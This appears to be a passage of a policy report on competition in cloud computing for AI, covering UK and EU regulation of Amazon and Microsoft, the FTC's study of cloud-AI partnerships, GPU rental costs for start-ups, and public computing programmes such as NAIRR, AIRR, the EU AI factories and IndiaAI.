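When the CMA checked progress in October 2026, AWS and Microsoft had both dropped fees for departing customers and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and move applications across clouds. In November it began collecting evidence from developers on both subjects, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the CMA plans another update in spring 2027. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA is keeping under review whether to open a full investigation.

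Nobody has published evidence that more customers are switching. Both companies will give the CMA figures on how many customers use the new arrangements. If switching stays below 1% even with free egress, the technical obstacles probably mattered more than the fees.

Microsoft had offered little on licensing, so the CMA opened a separate investigation into its business software in May 2026. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status (SMS) in business software, which would let the CMA set rules on licences for rival clouds. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). Adshead (2026) reports in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* that 25 organisations had supported designation by June. One of them, the Open Cloud Coalition, estimated that Microsoft's practices cost the public sector £60 million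 a year. Google is a member of the coalition and would benefit from cheaper licences.

### Gatekeeper status in the European Union

The European Union has gone further, with two laws that bind cloud providers. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission normally identifies gatekeepers by size, and one test is whether they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that this test had missed cloud providers because they mostly sign contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count.

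The Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper after investigating its position in the market. It opened investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 18 November 2025 and told both companies in June 2026 that it expected to designate them. It designated them on 8 December 2026, making them the first gatekeepers for cloud computing, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). They have six months to comply, and the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

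The Commission's reasons resemble the CMA's, but the Commission gave AI more weight. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had led the market for nearly two decades and that their proprietary technology made switching difficult. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the Commission also thinks large investments in AI services reinforce customers' dependence. The CMA had concluded in 2025 that AI was not yet changing competition much. Both authorities may have been right at the time, since the CMA relied mainly on evidence up to 2024 and expected AI to become more important.

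It is less clear what designation will change, because the drafters of the DMA were thinking mainly of app stores, search engines and social networks. Kirkwood identifies two duties that fit cloud services reasonably well. A gatekeeper must not restrict users from switching between the software services they reach through its platform, and it must let users move their data out continuously and in real time. Few of the other duties suit cloud computing, and none sets a price for renting chips or requires a provider to reserve some for small customers.

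The Commission is still running a third investigation, also opened in November 2025, into whether the DMA's duties are adequate for the cloud. Its outcome may matter more to customers than the designation.

Amazon had warned in June that gatekeeper status could deter investment and innovation in Europe. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, expects "more choice and fairer prices", according to *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA* (Woollacott, 2026).

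### The Data Act's rules on switching

The EU's Data Act applies to nearly all cloud providers, whatever their size. Its rules on switching providers took effect on 12 September 2025. The notice period can be at most two months, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months. It must keep the customer's data available for at least 30 days afterwards.

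Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge departing customers only what the move costs the provider, and after that date they may charge nothing. Customers who use two clouds at once may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them.

A provider of raw computing must take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get similar results from the new provider. A provider of software platforms must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. The Act does not require either to rebuild the customer's application, though rebuilding is often the most expensive part of a move.

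The Data Act does not treat a penalty for ending a contract early as a switching charge, which limits how much it helps companies that rent AI chips on long contracts. A start-up that has agreed to rent chips for three years can leave after two months' notice, but it may still owe much of the remaining rent.

Some of the voluntary changes in Britain simply extend the EU Data Act's benefits to British customers. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft capped its fees for moving data between clouds for customers in both the EU and Britain. Both companies have also agreed to apply the EU's future cloud compatibility standards in Britain where relevant.

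### The cloud providers' partnerships with AI developers

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A year later, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic.

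The investors had received more than a share in the developers. The FTC staff described several kinds of terms, though not every partnership included all of them:

- **Money:** The cloud providers had significant stakes, and some had rights to part of the developer's revenue.
- **Spending:** Developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services.
- **Rights:** Some investors had to be consulted on certain decisions, or had some control or exclusivity.
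- **Information:** Investors could receive technical and financial information that other companies could not get, and developers received discounted computing power.

If a cloud provider invests $4 billion in an AI developer that has to spend $3 billion of it on the provider's cloud, most of the money comes back to the provider as revenue, and the developer gets the computing power it needs. But rival cloud providers can compete only for what the developer has left to spend, and a developer with no such investor has to pay for its chips in cash.

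The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make computing power and engineers scarcer for other developers, make it harder for the partners to switch clouds, and give the investors an information advantage. They did not establish that any of this had happened, or that any term was illegal. The report omits many confidential contract details, so outsiders cannot judge how restrictive the terms were. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later.

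The CMA examined the same three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for investigation under British merger law.

The partnerships have since become much less exclusive. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider when the FTC began its study. In January 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy capacity from other providers if Microsoft declined to supply it, and in October 2025 it gave up that right of first refusal. At the same time, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon the following week, and since April 2026 it has been free to sell its products through any cloud.

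Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In November 2025 it added Microsoft as an investor and agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic.

So the staff's worry about developers being locked into one cloud has weakened, but investment and spending are now more closely linked. These commitments also take up much of the available capacity. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, $10 billion a year would rent about 380,000 chips around the clock. A cloud provider with such a contract has little need to sell to a start-up that wants 64 chips.

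### What a smaller developer pays

Prices for the same chip vary widely with the provider and the length of the contract. After a price cut in June 2025, Amazon charged about $6.90 an hour for each H100 rented on demand, which lets the customer stop at any time. In January 2026, it raised the price of the somewhat better H200 to about $5 an hour for reservations of one day to six months, paid in advance. Customers who committed to an H100 for a year paid about $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to a SemiAnalysis index.

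Neoclouds often prefer even longer contracts because they borrow to buy their chips, and lenders want guaranteed income. CoreWeave reported in its prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from contracts, mostly multi-year, that require customers to pay whether or not they use the chips.

Suppose a start-up needs 64 H100s and can rent them at $4 an hour per GPU on demand or $2.40 with a one-year commitment. These prices are illustrative but lie within the range above.

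| Time the start-up uses the chips | Cost on demand | Cost with a one-year commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $561,000 | $1,346,000 |
| 6 months | $1,121,000 | $1,346,000 |
| 9 months | $1,682,000 | $1,346,000 |
| 12 months | $2,243,000 | $1,346,000 |

The commitment becomes cheaper once the start-up uses the chips for more than 7.2 months:

break-even time = 12 months × committed price ÷ on-demand price

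A large developer can nearly always find another use for idle chips, but a start-up may train for three months and then spend three more studying the results or raising money. The lower price of a long contract is therefore often useless to a start-up. It may also struggle to get such a contract, because the provider has to trust that the start-up will still be in business at the end of the year.

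With a longer commitment, the start-up is also betting on future prices. If it signs for three years at $2 an hour, it will pay about $3.4 million. If one-year contracts cost $2.40 an hour in the first year, $1.80 in the second and $1.20 in the third as newer chips arrive, renting year by year would cost about $3.0 million. But if a shortage pushed the price to $3 in the second and third years, renting year by year would cost $4.7 million.

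Free credits can help a start-up in its first months. Google has offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits over two years, which would pay for 64 chips for about 46 days at $5 per chip per hour. The CMA noted that smaller cloud providers may be unable to match such offers, but it did not think credits were harming competition yet. It concluded much the same about agreements in which a customer promises to spend a certain total in return for a discount, because rivals could still compete against them profitably. Both findings concern competition, so a deal could still be bad for an individual start-up, whose software may depend on the provider's own tools by the time its credits run out.

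### The cost of moving the data

The start-up may also have a large collection of training data, say 500 terabytes of video. Amazon's standard price for sending data out to the internet falls from 9 cents a gigabyte to 5 cents as the volume grows:

| Part of the dataset | Price per gigabyte | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 terabytes | 9 cents | $900 |
| Next 40 terabytes | 8.5 cents | $3,400 |
| Next 100 terabytes | 7 cents | $7,000 |
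| Last 350 terabytes | 5 cents | $17,500 |
| Total | | $28,800 |

This is only about 2% of what the start-up would pay for its chips under the one-year commitment. For a company that only stores the data, at about $11,000 a month, it equals more than two and a half months of storage charges. Egress fees are therefore a much bigger obstacle for companies with large archives than for those that spend most of their money on AI chips.

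The fee matters more if the start-up keeps its data with Amazon and trains its models at a cheaper neocloud. Sending the whole dataset four times a year would cost $115,200 at standard prices. The new rules in Britain and the EU should reduce that to Amazon's own cost for the transfers, which customers cannot easily check.

### The providers' defence

Amazon, Microsoft and Google argue that their size benefits customers. The CMA partly agreed. It found that larger providers have lower average costs, and customers told it they valued the quality and range of the services. Customers might well pay more for computing in a country with twenty small cloud companies than in one with three large ones. However, Amazon and Microsoft would not have earned returns so far above their cost of capital if they had passed on all their savings to customers.

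Prices for AI chips have also fallen sharply at times, as when Amazon cut the on-demand price of its H100 machines by 44% in June 2025. But the January 2026 increase was about 15%, and SemiAnalysis's index for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chip prices normally fall with age, so an increase for the H100, which was released in 2022, is a sign of shortage. The increase does not show that the hyperscalers abused their position, because neoclouds raised their prices too.

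The best argument for the providers is that neoclouds compete with them. A start-up that only needs chips doesn't need Amazon's hundreds of other services, and the difference between $6.90 and $2.35 is a good reason to sign with a neocloud, even with the longer commitment. However, neoclouds depend on Nvidia for chips and sometimes for finance, and much of their capacity goes to the largest AI developers. A start-up with steady work and good credit can choose between suppliers, but one that needs 64 chips for three months has fewer options, and neither the DMA nor the British changes require anyone to offer it a shorter contract.

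## Public computing programmes for researchers and smaller companies

While competition authorities can make it cheaper to leave a cloud provider, several governments help researchers and small companies get computing power. They buy supercomputers or pay part of the cost of renting chips, so that these users get access free or at a reduced price. How much these programmes help depends on how much less computing power the users have than the largest companies, a gap researchers have measured in several ways.

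### How many chips academics can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for renting chips from a cloud provider, and 41% worked at institutions whose machines could not be combined for a single job. The sample was small, and people who felt short of chips may have been more likely to answer.

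*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found unequal access to GPUs among natural language processing researchers. Of 229 respondents, 62% said they could use fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people accounted for 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported. Colleagues who shared a cluster may each have counted the same chips, so the true total was probably lower.

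*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted by eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used thousands. Papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations, though this may partly reflect that well-known laboratories have both more chips and more readers. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it had used. Where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of authors said they had used more than the paper reported.

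Four GPUs are enough for some useful experiments. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few steps of training for several models and calculated how long full runs would take. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days. With well-chosen settings, four A100 GPUs could train it in 18 days. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take the same four GPUs 170 days, which is too long for most student projects.

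University clusters are larger, but many people share them. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 workshop report, put a typical campus or regional system at a few hundred data-centre GPUs. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, note that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from universities.

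The gap between countries is just as wide. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Epoch AI estimated the same year that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large clusters it tracked, and China had 15%. Those clusters held only a small part of the world's chips, but the estimate is consistent with the five American hyperscalers' share of more than 70%.

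### Four public programmes

The American, British, European and Indian programmes work quite differently:

| | United States: NAIRR | Britain: AIRR | EU: AI factories | India: IndiaAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No fixed number; agencies and companies contribute capacity | 5,448 Nvidia and 256 AMD | 19 sites; the largest machine has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | About 38,000, owned by private providers |
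| Main users | Researchers and teachers; some small companies with federal grants | Researchers, companies and public bodies | Start-ups and other companies; separate calls for researchers | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |
| Price | Free | Free | Free for start-ups and small companies | About 65 rupees ($0.70) an hour on average |
| Size of award | Varies by machine | 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | Up to 5,000 or 50,000 GPU hours on the quicker routes; more on request | Varies; one start-up received 4,096 chips for six months |
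| Waiting time | Monthly rounds | About a month for the smallest awards | Target of a few working days on the quicker routes | No standard time published |

The US National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot linked researchers with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). These partners and several federal agencies offer supercomputer time, cloud credits, data and models. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer.

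In September 2026, NSF made the NAIRR programme permanent by awarding the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). In 2023, a government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, mostly on computing and data. The $35 million pays for staff and coordination but not new chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR therefore still depends on what its partners are willing to contribute. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes a monthly cycle for allocating these resources.

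Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has its own machines, with most of its capacity in Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025. In October 2026, the funding agency UKRI replaced the programme's other machine, Dawn, with a new one in Cambridge called Zenith. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith quickstart* lists 32 units for AIRR users and 40 for others. Each unit has eight AMD chips, so AIRR users get 256 chips, with a combined peak speed on 16-bit numbers equal to that of about 650 H100s.

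Applicants can choose between several routes. The smallest, Gateway, offers up to 10,000 GPU hours for use within three months. Small and medium-sized companies can get up to 20,000 hours through Rapid Access, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million hours for larger projects in certain fields of science. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund get dedicated access.

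The European Union's AI factories combine supercomputers with training and technical help, and the EU had chosen 19 sites for them by October 2025. The largest machine is JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) placed it among the world's ten most powerful in November. Researchers have trained whole models on the EU's machines, including EuroLLM-9B, which covers all the EU's official languages and used about 400 H100 chips in Barcelona.

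The Indian government invites cloud companies to bid, settles a price for each type of chip, and pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. It does not buy most of the chips itself. Chinese compute vouchers work in a similar way. India's scheme had about 38,000 chips by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 the technology minister announced plans for 20,000 more. The average price of 65 rupees an hour covers chips of very different speeds, so an H100 can cost more.

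India has also made much larger awards than those in Britain's open calls. In 2025 it selected the start-up Sarvam to build an Indian language model and allocated it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, 13 times the largest award on the British list. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. Giving one company this many chips can produce a much larger model, but leaves fewer for everyone else.

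### What an award can train

GPU hours are easier to judge after converting them into FLOP. The GPU in each of Isambard-AI's chips has about the same peak speed as an H100. At 40% utilisation, a 10,000-hour award gives:

10,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The whole of Isambard-AI running for 30 days gives:

5,448 chips × 30 × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP

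The chip count comes from the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, which describes 1,362 units with four chips each, or 5,448 chips in total. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave a count of 5,444 before the machine was complete, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and newer models may well have used more.

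| Computing time | GPU hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Number needed to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 35,000 |
| Rapid Access award | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 18,000 |
| Largest award on the open list | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 | 250 |
| All of Isambard-AI for 30 days | 3.9 million | 5.6 × 10^24 | 90 |

Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to train a model of Grok 4's size, even if nobody else used it. But in about three weeks it could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek used for V3. The largest award on the open list would cover half of those chip-hours.

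A Gateway award's 10,000 chip-hours, spread evenly over three months, would keep fewer than five chips running all the time, about as many as a typical academic already had in 2024. But the researcher can use many chips at once, for instance 128 for just over three days, and the chips are faster than most academics' own. On Khandelwal and colleagues' figures, eight H100s could train Pythia-6.9B in 32 days. That is about 6,100 chip-hours, which a Gateway award would cover.

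Many projects don't involve training one large model. A team from Manchester and University College London used 50,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI to build more than 600 models for financial forecasting, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The models outperformed general-purpose forecasting models on financial data. A comparison like this needs many medium-sized runs, which a public machine can provide.

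### Gigafactories and the Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU wants some machines closer in size to those of the leading companies. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In 2025, the European Commission planned for about 100,000 advanced chips at each site, 18 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

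Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to raise more than €10 billion from its own budget and member states, and another €20 billion from private investors. Split among seven sites, that would be about €4.3 billion each, or €43,000 per planned chip, to cover the chip, the building and other equipment. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip, which is somewhat more in euros, and newer chips are more expensive, so the budget may be tight for sites of that size.

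Much of the money is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion has been committed so far. Private investors would provide two-thirds of the total and will want a return, so a gigafactory may have to charge many of its users commercial prices. Start-ups would benefit from another supplier, but they might not get the free access that the AI factories offer.

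On 3 June 2026, the Commission published a separate proposal for the wider market, the Cloud and AI Development Act. The proposal aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and would give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

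These criteria could affect smaller providers more directly than the capacity target. If a hospital or ministry has to consider whether a foreign government could demand its data or cut off its service, a European provider gains an advantage over Amazon or Microsoft. Public contracts would also give that provider the guaranteed income that lenders want. However, the hospital or ministry might pay more or get fewer services.

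Tripling capacity in five to seven years means growing by about 17% to 25% a year, while the world's AI chip capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because each new generation of chips does more work in the same building. Still, the target alone would probably not increase Europe's share of the world's AI computing power.

The Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree on the text (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*), and they can change it substantially. Digital Policy Alert lists it as under deliberation since June, and neither Parliament nor the governments appear to have adopted it as of early December 2026.

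### How quickly public machines fall behind

A government usually buys a supercomputer all at once, while hyperscalers add chips continuously. In April 2026, a minister told the British parliament that Isambard-AI still had the same number of chips as at its launch (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th (Salmon, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (2026)). These positions overstate the machines' standing, because the ranking tests high-precision scientific arithmetic and many of the largest company clusters never enter.

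The British government plans to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold by 2030. If that takes five years, capacity will grow about 1.8 times a year, much more slowly than the world's total AI compute has been growing. The programme could meet its target and still have a smaller share of the world total than when it started.

Older chips are still useful, as the rise in H100 rental prices in early 2026 suggests. Researchers who study how models learn, or who test a new method on a small model, don't need to match the largest developers. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the centre that operates Isambard-AI, makes a similar case for British companies: "you can still build something that's good enough" (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer*).

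A more urgent problem is the shortage of public chips. Olson reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity and that some applicants have asked for ten times the computing time available. An official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics found that AIRR met demand during its first phase but was already showing signs of strain as Sovereign AI's start-ups joined.

Forecasts of future demand are much less reliable. Salmon reports an estimate by another consultancy, Technopolis, that demand will rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The current figure equals about 4 million H100s running constantly. If it refers to Britain alone, British demand equals roughly a fifth of all the AI computing power that leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

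Technopolis reported that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing, but that figure more likely applies to the people who answered the survey, many of whom already used national machines. Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer, can supply at most 48 million chip-hours a year, about 0.1% of the lower estimate of demand.

### Where the money goes

Public programmes give more business to the companies whose power they are partly meant to offset. All of Isambard-AI's AI chips come from Nvidia. Researchers who use NAIRR's credits learn the tools of the cloud providers that donate the credits, and some of those researchers will later become paying customers. India's subsidies go to private cloud companies, which spend much of the money on imported chips. Stan points out that the chips in Europe's gigafactories will still be American.

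A government can reduce dependence on Nvidia by buying from several chip makers, as Britain has done in Cambridge with Intel and then AMD. This gives Nvidia's rivals a customer and researchers a reason to make their software work on other chips. But a small group with no software engineer to adapt its programs may get more done on Nvidia chips.

Public ownership can also cost less than renting. If Isambard-AI runs constantly for five years, its £225 million cost comes to about £0.94 ($1.25) for each of its roughly 239 million chip-hours. Electricity and staff may add to that, but one-year commercial contracts for an H100 cost about $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Khandelwal and colleagues found a larger difference in 2024, when an eight-chip A100 machine cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. These savings depend on keeping the chips busy, which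 has not been a problem in Bristol.

### Research awards and commercial products

A company selling an AI product needs chips every day for as long as it has customers. Running eight chips for a year takes about 70,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of seven Gateway awards, and each award expires after three months. Rapid Access covers only work done before a product goes on sale. According to Olson, about three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research, and most of the rest goes to research and development at small and medium-sized companies.

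British subsidy rules also make awards less generous as a project gets closer to market. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* limits the share of a company's project costs that free computing can cover. Suppose a small company receives 10,000 hours, worth £25,000 at an illustrative £2.50 an hour:

| Type of project | Maximum share covered by free computing | Minimum the company must spend itself |
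|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study or industrial research | 70% | £10,700 |
| Experimental development | 45% | £30,600 |

Staff costs can count towards the company's share, so a start-up with two engineers on the project would probably meet either condition. The limits for a large company are 50% and 25%. These limits stop the government from paying for most of a product that competes with unsubsidised rivals.

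Public computing can still help a company develop a product. Cosine, a British start-up, is using Isambard-AI to train a language model that banks and other regulated businesses could run on their own servers, and it plans to offer the model in early 2027. The Bristol centre is also preparing services for running finished models, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. India's scheme is better suited to companies that need chips for longer, because it lowers the rent instead of granting a fixed number of hours.

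Free access to computing power doesn't reach all researchers equally. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of users of the older national computing programmes and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These universities have staff who can help with applications and adapt software. A lecturer with a heavy teaching load at another university may have neither the help nor the time to apply.

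### Would the work have happened anyway?

A public machine adds little if its users would have found chips elsewhere. In a May 2026 survey that Olson cites, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work they could not have done without free access. Their projects include an AI model at Oxford to help design personalised cancer vaccines and one at Imperial College London that might detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood test. Khandelwal and colleagues found that most academics had no cloud budget, which makes the users' claim more believable.

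However, people who receive free computing time have a reason to say that they need it. Without it, some might have found a grant, used a smaller model or waited for their university's cluster. About two-fifths of users told London Economics that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services, but that category ranges from a new method to a product on sale. A companion report estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing, a figure that depends heavily on how much of the work would have happened without the money.

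UKRI could get better evidence from the way it allocates Gateway awards. It sorts applications into three tiers and uses partial randomisation when it cannot support all those of similar quality, so chance largely determines which of these applicants get chips. Researchers could follow the successful and unsuccessful ones for two or three years and compare their papers, software, products and later funding. If the unsuccessful applicants did nearly as well, most of them probably found chips elsewhere. If they dropped their projects or did much smaller ones, that would be far stronger evidence for public computing than a survey of satisfied users.
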